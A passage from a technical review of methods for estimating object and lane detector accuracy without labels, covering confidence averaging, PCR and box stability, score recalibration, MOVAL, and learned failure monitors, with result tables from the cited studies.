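| PCR | 3.5 | 5.7 | 4.61 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.57 |
| Mean mAP of the other datasets | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

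(For PCR, the running text of the study gives 5.03 and 3.60, but the individual results average to 4.61 and 3.57.)

For vehicles, PCR has roughly half the error of average confidence. For pedestrians, average confidence is slightly more accurate than box stability overall, because switching to corrupted images increases box stability's error more.

Both PCR scores depend on confidence scores. When Yoo and colleagues removed the confidence weights from the consistency score, its error in one test rose from 6.64 to 8.24 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence against taking a plain average of confidence scores than against using the scores at all, because they still hold information that the average loses.

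PCR's lead may be somewhat overstated. Yoo and colleagues tuned its settings on the same errors they report for the tests, but left the rival methods at the cut-offs chosen for the earlier altered images. However, PCR beat box stability with every setting they tried.

The guess is again hard to beat for vehicles. When the line comes from corrupted images, PCR has a larger error than the guess, and a combination of PCR and box stability has about the same error as the guess, at 5.15 points. This comparison unfairly favors the guess, though, because the guess comes from unaltered images, like the test images, while the lines come from corrupted ones.

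### Estimates that hardly vary

The results for single datasets suggest why average confidence does so badly with the corrupted images. For RetinaNet with the convolutional backbone, its error grows almost exactly in step with the true mAP. The line comes largely from damaged images with a low mAP, so the estimates were most likely too low. On that assumption, they work out as follows:

| Dataset | True mAP | Estimate from average confidence | Estimate from PCR |
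|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 42.4% | 18.4% | 28.6% |
| Cityscapes | 40.5% | 19.6% | 31.0% |
| COCO | 34.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |
| Self-driving | 32.0% | 20.1% | 26.9% |
| Traffic | 26.2% | 19.8% | 25.8% |

Average confidence gives an estimate of about 20% for every dataset, however well the detector does on it. The same calculation for box stability gives 19% to 22% on all ten datasets. The PCR estimates are also too low, but they are higher for some of the easier datasets.

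If this reading is right, the regression underestimated the detector's performance, even though the raw scores may have been too high. Whether a regression overestimates or underestimates performance depends on the images used to fit it.

Estimates can also be too high on difficult images. Yoo and colleagues tested the estimates on the 10% of images in each vehicle dataset where the detector did worst. With the ordinary line, PCR was off by 13.1 points and box stability by 13.9. Most of these estimates were probably too high, because the true mAP on such images is very low. Using the separate lines described earlier for sample sets below 5% mAP reduced the errors to 5.6 and 6.7 points.

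### Lane detection

Average confidence does better in a test on lane markings. In *LanePerf*, Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025) trained the lane detector CLRNet on one type of driving video, such as residential streets or clear weather, and tested it on ten others. For each segment of about 200 frames, they used average confidence directly as the estimate of F1, without a regression, and compared it with the true F1.

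| Method | Mean error in F1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 |
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 |
| Distance between lane features | 0.168 | 0.628 |
| Difference of Confidence | 0.176 | 0.669 |
| ATC | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| Energy score | 0.213 | 0.559 |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the segments in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

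Difference of Confidence measures the gap between F1 and average confidence on familiar images and adjusts new estimates by that amount. This can't change the order of the segments, so the rank correlation is the same as for average confidence. But the error was larger in all ten conditions. Wu and colleagues conclude that such corrections fit the familiar images too closely.

Wu and colleagues trained a small network, LanePerf, on labelled segments to predict F1. It combines features of the detected lanes with a description of the whole image from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. A version that used only the image description predicted F1 less accurately than the detector's average confidence did, so the lane features were necessary.

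Average confidence had the lowest error of all the methods on highways (0.074) and at night (0.098). Its largest error, 0.195, was in parking lots, where the true F1 was 0.37. CLRNet discards lanes that score below 0.4, so the average for a segment with any detected lanes is at least 0.4 and overestimates F1 whenever the true F1 is lower than that.

Average confidence is also misleading in lane detection when the detector returns an empty list. In one example, with segments of 50 frames, the car was turning and there were no lanes to detect. CLRNet correctly returned none, but average confidence defaulted to 0. LanePerf's estimate was closer to the true value because it replaces the missing lane features with a learned placeholder and still has the image description.

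### Agreement between altered copies

In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead try to determine which of two detectors does better on a particular image. They make nine slightly altered copies of the image, for example by changing the brightness or adding noise, and run each detector on every copy. For every pair of copies, they match the detector's boxes and average the IoUs above 0.5, counting a pair without any matches as 0. A detector's consensus score is the average over all pairs.

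In an example with three copies, the matched boxes have IoUs of 0.56 and 0.60 in the first pair and 0.59 in the second. The only overlap in the third pair is 0.47, which is too low to count. The pairs score 0.58, 0.59 and 0, so the consensus score is 0.39.

The idea is that a better detector is less easily misled by small changes. But an advertising poster that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian in all nine copies also gets a high score, and an empty road gets 0 even if the detector correctly detects nothing.

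The main test compares a Faster R-CNN with a RetinaNet on 1,000 KITTI images. On only 130 of these images, the consensus score and F1 favoured the same detector 95% of the time. Manoharan and colleagues left out the other 870 because the two detectors differed too little in F1 or in consensus score. A user without labels could not tell which images to leave out based on F1. With a less strict limit on the consensus score, agreement fell to 75%. Between a barely trained Faster R-CNN and a fully trained one, agreement was 73% even with the stricter type of limit.

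Mean confidence agreed with F1 in only 55% of cases, with a rank correlation of −0.09. This is close to chance, but it is weak evidence against mean confidence for three reasons:

- It covers only 74 images.
- Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet compute their scores differently, so a higher mean doesn't indicate the better detector. Following one detector over time is an easier task.
- The published limit for a clear difference in mean confidence is 1.00, which is the largest difference that two averages between 0 and 1 can have. The scale behind the result is therefore unclear.

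### A reference from outside the detector

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) looks for the cause of these errors in the detector's own decisions. It analyses average confidence using optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, and finds that methods of this type tend to overestimate performance under distribution shift. The size of the error depends on how far the detector's mix of predicted labels differs from the true mix. The paper proposes comparing the detector's output with a reference that doesn't depend on its predicted labels.

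*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of the model under test with those of a large pretrained model, and estimates performance by how well the tested model agrees with the combination. This could expose the tested model's confident errors if the pretrained model doesn't share them. However, it loses the main advantage of mean confidence, which is not needing a second model.

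### What the tests cover

Most of the results for object detectors concern a single class. When Yang and colleagues estimated mAP for cars and people with one detector, box stability was off by 4.29 points on average and average confidence by 5.13. For cars in KITTI, however, every method was off by more than 10 points. In a similar test by Yoo and colleagues, PCR was off by 7.75 points and box stability by 7.96.

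RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are also fairly old designs, and neither group tested a detector from the DETR family.

Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because the results are hard to reproduce. Yoo and colleagues found that the published code for box stability differed slightly from the paper's description, and had to modify it. For RetinaNet with the transformer backbone, Yang and colleagues report an error of 3.44 points for ATC, while Yoo and colleagues report 11.20 with the same cut-off. Most of that error comes from DETRAC, where ATC was off by 62 points. The true mAP there was 39.9%, so the estimate must have been below 0% or above 100%.

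An accurate estimate for a dataset doesn't show which frames the detector fails on. Yang and colleagues compared box stability with accuracy on individual images and found only a weak relationship.

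## Can recalibration make the average trustworthy?

Recalibration replaces each confidence score with a corrected one, so that about 80% of the detections with a corrected score of 0.8 are right. Developers fit the correction on labelled images that the detector did not train on. On similar images, the correction can bring mean confidence close to precision. It can be wrong in new conditions, and it never accounts for objects the detector missed.

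### Correcting scores after training

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output z by a number T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid σ:

corrected score = σ(z / T)

A sigmoid score of 0.9 comes from a raw output of 2.2. Dividing this by a temperature of T = 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.75. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.55, and 0.2 becomes 0.33. Temperatures above 1 pull all scores towards 0.5, and those below 1 push them away from it. The developer usually chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled images.

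No temperature can move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so the method fails when most detections scored just above 0.5 are wrong. Platt scaling solves this by adding a shift b:

corrected score = σ(a × z + b)

For the earlier example with two bins, if all the detections in a bin have the same score, the two methods give:

| | Score of 0.90 | Score of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual precision | 0.80 | 0.45 |
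| Temperature scaling, T = 1.58 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.89 and b = −0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With Platt scaling, the mean confidence of all 100 detections falls from 0.78 to 0.66, which is their precision.

Isotonic regression corrects scores without assuming a formula, requiring only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected score. The method sorts the detections by score, gives each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and averages neighbouring values wherever they fall. Suppose the detections scored 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 are right and those scored 0.55 and 0.70 are wrong. The value falls from 1 at 0.60 to 0 at 0.70, so both become 0.5. The corrected scores, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Five detections are far too few in practice, because the method would give every new detection scored above 0.8 a corrected score of 1.

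The developer also has to decide what the corrected score should estimate. To estimate precision, the developer would set the target to 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer each box's IoU as the target, so that the corrected score estimates how well the box fits. The average of such scores would estimate mean IoU and would be too low as an estimate of precision.

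A correction can also change which boxes the system outputs. In the example, Platt scaling lowers the 40 middling scores to 0.45, so an operating threshold of 0.5 would remove all 40 boxes, 18 of which are correct. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore choose two thresholds for each class, one to remove low-scoring boxes before the correction and an operating threshold to apply to the corrected scores.

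### Taking box size and position into account

A correction based only on the score can't help if small and large boxes with the same score differ in reliability. Küppers and colleagues addressed this in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). Their correction uses the position of the box's centre and the box's width and height, all relative to the image size, as well as the score:

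corrected score = P(correct | score, box)

In the earlier example, a detector gave a score of 0.6 to both large boxes, which were right 80% of the time, and small boxes, which were right 40% of the time. A correction based on the score alone leaves both at 0.6. A correction that also uses box size can change them to 0.8 and 0.4. On a street where all the pedestrians are far away, and so have small boxes, mean confidence would then match the precision of 0.40.

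*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* demonstrates this with artificial data in which the error depends on position. Ordinary methods fail on this data, but versions that include position succeed. Such a correction can also affect detection performance, as *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) points out, because it can rank a large box above a small one that originally scored higher. Platt scaling for a single class cannot do this as long as *a* is positive.

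### Calibrating during training

Other methods change the training itself. Munir, Khan and colleagues, in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, add a term to the detector's usual loss. They divide the detections in each small batch of training images into four groups, with 0.5 as the boundary between confident and unconfident:

| | Score of at least 0.5 | Score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | AC | AN |
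| Wrong | IC | IN |

The extra loss is

log(1 + (AN + IC) / (AC + IN))

Suppose a batch has five confident correct detections, one unconfident correct one, two confident wrong ones and two unconfident wrong ones. The loss is log(1 + 3/7), or 0.36. If the scores of the two confident wrong detections drop below 0.5, the loss falls to log(1 + 1/9), or 0.11. Training can't work with counts that jump between whole numbers, so Munir and colleagues replace them with sums that change smoothly with the scores.

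This loss rewards a detector for giving high scores to correct boxes and low scores to wrong ones. It doesn't directly require that 70% of boxes scored 0.7 be correct, and it doesn't account for missed objects.

The extra loss reduced Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 13.8% to 9.9% on Cityscapes and from 19.5% to 12.5% on Foggy Cityscapes. mAP was unchanged on Cityscapes and slightly higher on Foggy Cityscapes.

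*Cal-DETR* (2023) modifies the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into detections, and adds a regulariser that mixes raw outputs during training. It uses the variation between the decoder's layers as a measure of uncertainty. Both methods require the developer to retrain the detector, so a company that has bought a finished detector can't use them.

### Comparing the two approaches

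Munir and colleagues found temperature scaling much worse than their own method. On COCO it raised D-ECE from 12.8% to 14.2%, and on BDD100K from 11.7% to 24.5%. Kuzucu and colleagues later repeated the comparison on COCO with better-designed corrections, again for Deformable DETR:

| Method | D-ECE at threshold 0.3 | D-ECE at LRP thresholds | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8% | 15.0% | 44.1% |
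| Loss of Munir and colleagues | 9.8% | 11.4% | 43.6% |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7% | 9.7% | 44.4% |
| Platt scaling | 0.9% | 2.4% | 44.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 2.6% | 44.1% |

The choice of labelled images explains much of the difference. Earlier studies had fitted temperatures for COCO detectors on images from Objects365. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on Objects365 too, D-ECE on COCO was 14.2%, worse than with no correction. D-ECE was 1.3% when they fitted the regression on COCO images instead.

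The design of the correction also matters. On Cityscapes, a single temperature for all classes left LaECE₀ at 20.9%. Fitting a separate temperature for each class, and excluding the low-scoring boxes that would otherwise dominate the fit, lowered it to 12.7%. Adding a shift term, as in Platt scaling, lowered it further to 9.6%.

Corrections after training also reduced calibration error for all 14 COCO detectors in the study. Their LaECE₀ ranged from 10.6% to 34.4% before isotonic regression and from 6.7% to 8.9% after it. For UP-DETR, which was strongly overconfident, LaECE₀ fell from 34.4% to 8.2%. The error left after correction was around 17% with about 1,000 object classes, many of them rare.

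The comparison favours these corrections in two ways. They use labelled validation images that the training-time methods don't need, and Kuzucu and colleagues fitted them separately for each measure of error. The isotonic regression in the table, fitted to precision, had a LaECE of 15.7%, while Cal-DETR had 12.9%. But *Query2Uncertainty* reports a similar result for a camera-based 3D detector. Cal-DETR slightly increased D-ECE, from 8.6% to 9.3%, while isotonic regression for each class lowered it to 3.0%. (Cal-DETR was designed for detection in two dimensions, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

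A correction after training is therefore the better choice for a user who wants mean confidence to match precision in familiar conditions. It also takes less computation, because the developer can fit it without retraining the detector.

### What happens when conditions change

The correction depends on the images used to fit it. Suppose that detections scored 0.9 are right 75% of the time on ordinary roads, so the developer sets the temperature to 2, which lowers those scores to 0.75. In fog, such detections might be right only 50% of the time, but their corrected score would still be 0.75. Their mean score would overstate precision by 25 percentage points, compared with 40 without the correction.

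Kuzucu and colleagues tested how well corrections fitted on familiar images carry over. These are the LaECE₀ values for Deformable DETR, which include the uncorrected figures given earlier:

| Fitted on | Tested on | No correction | Cal-DETR | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | COCO | 12.7% | 11.6% | 7.7% |
| COCO | corrupted COCO | 14.6% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| COCO | Objects365 | 16.4% | 18.8% | 17.2% |
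| Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 20.3% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Cityscapes | corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4% | 23.0% | 16.4% |
| Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

(For Cal-DETR, the first column refers to the training images.)

The correction remained useful in simulated fog, lost much of its benefit on corrupted street scenes, and made the scores slightly worse on Objects365. It hardly affected detection, changing the LRP error by at most 0.4 percentage points in any of these tests. In fog, the error was 69.4% before the correction and 69.5% after it, because the detector still missed the same objects.

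Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove for classifiers exactly when calibration carries over. They assume covariate shift (different images, same correct answers). Calibration then carries over if and only if, at every score s, the average true probability of being correct stays the same:

average of P(correct | image) at score s, familiar images = average of P(correct | image) at score s, new images

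For example, a fleet of cars might have driven equally in the morning and evening, with detections scored 0.9 being right 75% of the time in both. If the fleet now drives only in the morning, the mix of images changes but the correction still works. The correction fails in the fog example because detections with the same score are now wrong more often.

Checking this requirement directly takes labelled images from the new conditions. Dong and colleagues instead estimate the missing probabilities with an additional output layer, trained on familiar images, and retrain the classifier so that the averages match. These estimates could be wrong on unfamiliar images. Garg and colleagues state in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about how conditions have changed, determining a model's accuracy from unlabelled images is as hard as finding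 the best possible model for them.

### Using the drop in confidence

Difference of Confidences (DoC) leaves the individual scores alone and uses the change in their average. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, define it for classifiers as

DoC = mean confidence on familiar images − mean confidence on new images

Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 80% on familiar images, and a mean confidence of 0.82 on new images. Using the new mean directly as the accuracy estimate would imply that accuracy has risen to 82%. The difference of confidences (DoC) is 0.08, so the simplest version of the method subtracts eight points from the known accuracy and estimates 72%. This removes any overconfidence that is the same on both sets.

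But accuracy may fall faster than confidence, so Guillory and colleagues also use artificially altered images to fit a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from DoC. If accuracy fell twice as much as confidence on those images, the estimate in the example would be 64%.

They fitted the line on synthetic changes and tested it on natural ones, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. On average, the classifiers were 23 percentage points less accurate on these images than on familiar ones. The regression with DoC had about 46% less estimation error than the other methods. Several measures of the distance between old and new images had worked on held-out synthetic changes, but on natural ones they gave poorer estimates than plain average confidence.

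DoC has the same problem with missed objects when it is applied to detectors. In the earlier fog example, mean confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.90 as the detector lost most of the objects. DoC is −0.05, so the simplest version would predict a five-point improvement. A correction of this kind also did worse than average confidence in the lane detection test.

### MOVAL

The strongest evidence for estimates based on scores comes from MOVAL, a tool by Li and colleagues. It corrects the scores of each class separately. With temperature scaling, for example, it chooses a temperature for class j so that

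mean confidence of predictions for class j = accuracy of predictions for class j

Calibrating each class separately matters when some classes are rare. A model trained on such data tends to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single temperature can match the overall accuracy while leaving both errors in place. Li and colleagues apply the same per-class approach to DoC and ATC.

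MOVAL uses other confidence measures besides the highest class probability, including entropy and energy, which is calculated from all the raw outputs. The ensemble version averages the probabilities from three calibrated estimates, with a different combination for each task.

Li and colleagues ran 6,572 tests on six tasks. They report that MOVAL reduces estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than 50% in segmentation, compared with the best existing methods. The detailed results are as follows, with errors in percentage points:

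| Task | Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL ensemble | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, three tasks | accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 | 36.4% |
| 2D segmentation | F1 | 7.05 | 3.44 | 51.2% |
| 3D segmentation | F1 | 16.13 | 7.74 | 52.0% |

Two of the three classification tasks use small everyday images with artificial corruptions, which probably explains why the reduction for all three is smaller than 43%.

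Recalibration needs little labelled data. Li and colleagues recommend about 60 samples for classification, 12 image slices for 2D segmentation and six scans for 3D segmentation to get the most stable results. A hospital could collect that many labelled examples much more easily than a new training set.

MOVAL was tested on classifying small images and skin lesions, and on segmenting the heart, the prostate and brain lesions in MRI scans, but not on box detection. Every image or pixel in these tasks has a probability, whereas an object that a detector misses has none, so MOVAL's success with recall and F1 does not carry over to detection.

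MOVAL's weak point is precision, which a detector's mean confidence could estimate. In classification, its error for precision was 24.1 points, compared with 27.3 for the best existing method. Li and colleagues advise against relying on MOVAL alone when precision is the priority. They recommend checking the estimate on a modest labelled sample if the class proportions have changed much or the class of interest is very rare.

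MOVAL's developers designed it for changes of scanner, hospital or imaging protocol. They warn that if the relationship between confidence and correctness changes fundamentally, the correction may not carry over, and that users should check it on a small labelled sample.

### Corrections that respond to unfamiliar input

A fixed temperature applies the same correction to a clear image and a foggy one. Newer methods measure how unfamiliar each input is and adjust the correction accordingly.

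*Query2Uncertainty* does this for detectors of the DETR family that locate objects in three dimensions. Such a detector represents each possible object as a list of 256 numbers, called a query. After training, a second model learns which queries are typical of correct detections. For a new detection, it calculates a density, which is high if the query resembles those from training and low if it does not. In the version based on temperature scaling, the temperature becomes

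T(query) = T × (1 + γ × tanh(w × d))

where d is the density relative to its usual value, w is a weight fitted on labelled images, and γ limits the size of the adjustment. If an unfamiliar query raises the temperature from 2 to 2.8, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.69 instead of 0.75.

The tests covered a camera-based detector called PETR and a lidar-based one called SECOND. The developers fitted all corrections on familiar nuScenes images or scans. These are the D-ECE values for isotonic regression with a separate correction for each class:

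| Test | No correction | Ordinary correction | With density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, familiar | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| PETR, corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| SECOND, familiar | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| SECOND, corrupted | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| PETR, fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

On corrupted data, the ordinary correction produced nearly all of the improvement, and the density added only about 0.2 points. The remaining error was more than twice as large as on familiar data. The density helped more in the move from Boston to Singapore. Correcting each class separately also mattered, because a single isotonic correction for all classes lowered PETR's error on corrupted images only to 12.0%.

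The density model takes about 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on a data-centre graphics card. A simpler model takes 0.6 milliseconds and is almost as accurate. Both need access to the detector's internal queries, so a user who receives only boxes and scores can't use them. The correction left mAP almost unchanged, so it recovered few, if any, missed objects.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a different task. As a small robot car drives around an indoor track, a network uses a camera image to predict whether the car will still be safely on the track a number of steps later. The score is the predicted probability that it will be.

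To recognise unfamiliar images, Mao and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it has trained only on normal images, it reconstructs unusual ones poorly. The size of the reconstruction error gives an anomaly score ρ between 0 and 1, and a second score, δ, measures unusual steering and motion. The temperature is then

T × e^(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

With a weight of 0.7 for ρ, a completely unfamiliar image doubles the temperature. If T is normally 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.63 instead of 0.75. Before applying the temperature, the system averages its predictions for the original image and eight slightly altered copies.

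Mao and colleagues fitted the weights on artificial disturbances and tested the method on four kinds it had not trained on: darkness, blur, faulty steering and delayed processing. The average calibration error (ECE) was:

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best competing method, which also uses density | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies only | 0.162 |
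| Anomaly-informed calibration | 0.116 |

The image score ρ accounted for the improvement over averaging alone, and adding δ made no significant difference. When the steering failed, the car left its usual path and the camera images became unusual as well.

The predictions remained poor, though. Before any correction, the network's AUROC for telling safe situations from unsafe ones was 0.944 in normal conditions and 0.676 in darkness. For the longest predictions in darkness it was 0.547, close to chance. Raising the temperature moves the network's confidence scores towards 0.5, which makes them less misleading but no better at distinguishing safe situations from unsafe ones.

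Temperature scaling is also of limited use for object detection because it can move scores towards 0.5 but not past it. If a detector's scores are all above 0.5 and only 30% of its boxes are correct in new conditions, no temperature can bring the mean score down to 0.30. Lowering scores can also be the wrong correction. On the corrupted driving images of Oksuz and colleagues, 88% of the boxes were still correct, although recall had fallen to 25%. Lowering the scores because the images looked unfamiliar could have made mean confidence a worse estimate of precision, even though a lower mean would have been a better warning of a problem.

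## Do monitors trained to predict failure do better?

Recalibration changes the scores of the boxes a detector returns, but it can't reveal an object the detector missed. A learned monitor is a second, smaller model trained on the detector's past errors to predict whether the detector is failing on each new frame. Researchers also call this approach introspection or self-assessment.

On familiar data, learned monitors usually recognise failures better than mean confidence does, but their lead is less certain in new conditions. Part of that lead comes from training on labelled failures, and a developer could apply the same training to the confidence scores.

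### How to build a monitor

Rahman and colleagues proceeded as follows, and most later monitors use similar steps:

1. Train the detector, here a Faster R-CNN for cars and people, on 60% of the annotated images. Then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on another 20% of the images and compare its output with the ground truth.
3. Mark each of these frames as a failure or a success.
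4. Record values that the detector computes internally for each frame.
5. Train a small classifier to predict the mark from these values.
6. Test the classifier on the last 20% of the images.

The images in step 2 must be new to the detector, because a detector makes unusually few errors on its own training images. If it misses 20% of the objects in new images but only 2% in its training images, a monitor trained on the latter would have few failures to learn from, and those failures might not be typical.

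The internal values come from the last layer of the detector's backbone, which produces many activation maps. Each map is a coarse grid that shows how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Rahman and colleagues reduce each map to its mean, maximum and standard deviation. For example, a map with the four values 0, 0, 1 and 7 becomes 2, 7 and about 2.9. The larger of their two backbones, ResNet50, produces 2,048 maps, so the classifier receives 6,144 numbers per frame. It returns a probability that the frame is a failure.

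Once the monitor is trained, it needs no labels, and it can raise an alarm even if the detector returns no boxes at all.

### Two definitions of failure

Rahman and colleagues count a frame as a failure if its per-frame mAP is below a chosen percentile. With the 20th percentile, the worst 20% of frames count as failures, however good the detector is.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, instead count a frame as an error if the detector misses at least one annotated object, meaning that no box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.5 with it. They point out that mAP can hide a missed object because it averages over classes.

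The two definitions can give opposite results. In this example, the mAP limit is 0.6:

| Frame | Per-frame mAP | Low mAP? | Missed object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cars, of which the detector finds 19 | 0.95 | no | yes |
| One pedestrian, found, but a poster gets a higher "person" score | 0.50 | yes | no |

A missed-object label also depends heavily on how crowded the scene is. If a detector has an independent 5% chance of missing each object, it fails on 5% of frames with one object and 64% of frames with 20. A monitor could then do fairly well just by estimating the number of objects.

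The label gives a distant parked car the same weight as a pedestrian directly ahead. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) therefore counts only objects up to 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to either side. By this definition, its lidar detector makes an error in 15% of the test frames.

### Origins in robotics

The idea of introspection came to computer vision from robotics. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a small drone that flies between trees with a single forward-facing camera. The drone's software estimates the distance to everything in view and then checks 78 possible flight paths for collisions.

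The monitor learned to predict how many of these paths the software would classify correctly. The training labels came from a stereo camera on the same drone, which measures depth more reliably, so nobody had to annotate the 60,000 images by hand. Unlike the monitors for object detectors described here, this one used only the camera images and the motion between them, so it could raise an alarm before the depth software finished.

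When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways or up and down for three seconds to get better images. With the monitor, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. The monitor also identified bad depth maps better than the software's own measure of uncertainty did. Daftry and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining the two where a system has enough computing power for both.

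### Mean confidence against internal features

Rahman and colleagues applied this approach to per-frame mAP and compared their monitor with two simple signals: the mean of the confidence scores above 0.5 and the number of boxes scored above 0.5. They report the AUROC, the probability that a failure signal ranks a randomly chosen failed frame above a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has 0.5.

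The detector and the monitor trained on one driving dataset, KITTI or BDD, and the researchers tested them on the same dataset or the other one:

| Trained on | Tested on | Backbone | Mean confidence | Number of boxes | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.320 | 0.128 | 0.902 |
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.358 | 0.110 | 0.846 |
| BDD | BDD | ResNet18 | 0.653 | 0.368 | 0.820 |
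| BDD | BDD | ResNet50 | 0.665 | 0.363 | 0.795 |
| BDD | KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.507 | 0.381 | 0.696 |
| BDD | KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.566 | 0.447 | 0.587 |
| KITTI | BDD | ResNet18 | 0.623 | 0.465 | 0.856 |
| KITTI | BDD | ResNet50 | 0.710 | 0.497 | 0.825 |

The monitor scores higher in every row, but the comparison overstates its advantage. A signal with an AUROC below 0.5 points the wrong way but is still useful, because reversing its sign turns an AUROC of 0.320 into 0.680. When the detector was trained and tested on KITTI, its mean confidence tended to be higher in the frames where it failed. The survivor effect could explain this, since a detector that finds only the two most obvious cars has a high mean confidence, but Rahman and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

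The number of boxes is a more extreme case. Rahman and colleagues treated a high number as a warning, but on KITTI it was usually the frames with few boxes that failed. With its sign reversed, the number of boxes would have an AUROC of 0.872 with ResNet18 and 0.890 with ResNet50. The second value is higher than the monitor's 0.846.

Rahman and colleagues don't say explicitly whether they trained a classifier on these two signals, but the results suggest they did not. A classifier trained on KITTI failures would have learned that few boxes indicate failure, and would probably not have scored as low as 0.110 on other KITTI images. The table therefore appears to compare a trained monitor with untrained signals whose direction the researchers had guessed.

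Correcting the direction would not be enough on BDD, where reversing the box-count signal gives an AUROC of only about 0.63. For mean confidence, the right direction depends on the dataset. A developer who reversed the signal after finding that a high mean indicates failure on KITTI would get an AUROC of 0.377 or 0.290 when they used the same detector on BDD.

Rahman and colleagues also trained monitors on features from two networks unrelated to the detector, one trained to classify everyday images and the other to recognise kinds of places. On familiar data, the better of these monitors scored 0.744 to 0.851, only 0.015 to 0.067 below the monitor that used the detector's own features. Much of what the monitor learned may therefore be which scenes are difficult, and any good description of the image can provide that information.

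At its operating threshold, the monitor flagged 52% to 66% of the failed frames on familiar data and 79% to 82% on the other dataset. Rahman and colleagues don't report how many successful frames it flagged. The increase could just mean that the monitor flagged more frames overall, since a monitor that flags every frame would catch 100% of the failures.

### Ten frames at a time

The mAP of a single frame can change abruptly even when the scene barely changes, which leads to unnecessary alarms. A follow-up paper, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), instead predicts the mAP for a sliding window of ten frames.

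The new monitor takes features from all convolutional layers of the backbone. For each layer, it averages the activation maps into one map, which shows where in the image the layer responded. It then stacks each layer's maps from the ten frames and combines the stacks from the first layer to the last. It predicts which of five mAP bands, each 0.2 wide, the ten-frame window falls in. A window counts as a failure if its mAP is below 0.4.

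The detector, the monitor and the final test each used a different dataset. Both rival methods were small trained classifiers, so neither depended on a guessed direction. One received the mean and median confidence together with the boxes' sizes and overlaps. The other received averages from the backbone's last layer. These are the AUROC values for Faster R-CNN:

| Detector trained on | Monitor trained on | Tested on | Scores and boxes | Last layer | All layers |
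|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | KITTI | Waymo | 0.648 | 0.644 | 0.873 |
| BDD | Waymo | KITTI | 0.537 | 0.589 | 0.891 |
| KITTI | BDD | Waymo | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.892 |
| KITTI | Waymo | BDD | 0.528 | 0.560 | 0.929 |

Internal features from the last layer were hardly better than scores and boxes. The new monitor did much better. Unlike the last-layer classifier, it uses every layer, keeps the positions within the image and learns five bands instead of two. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes matters most.

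The figures also contain errors. For RetinaNet, the results for scores and boxes are the same numbers as for Faster R-CNN in a different order, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. In one RetinaNet test, the monitor is reported to find 95.3% of failures at a false alarm rate of 5%, but to need a rate of 10.9% to find 95%, and these can't both be right. The monitor's advantage over the other methods is too large for such mistakes to explain easily, but the result needs to be replicated independently.

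### Training a monitor on the scores

Keser and Knoll provide a fairer test for confidence scores, because one of their monitors is a classifier trained on the scores alone. They compare it with three monitors trained on internal features:

- One uses averages from the last layer of the backbone.
- One does the same after removing weak activations.
- Their own method, Layer Feature Attention (LFA), uses averages from four layers. A small transformer learns how much weight to give each layer.

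All of them predict whether the detector missed an object. The table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of error frames for which the monitor raised no alarm:

| Monitor's input | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
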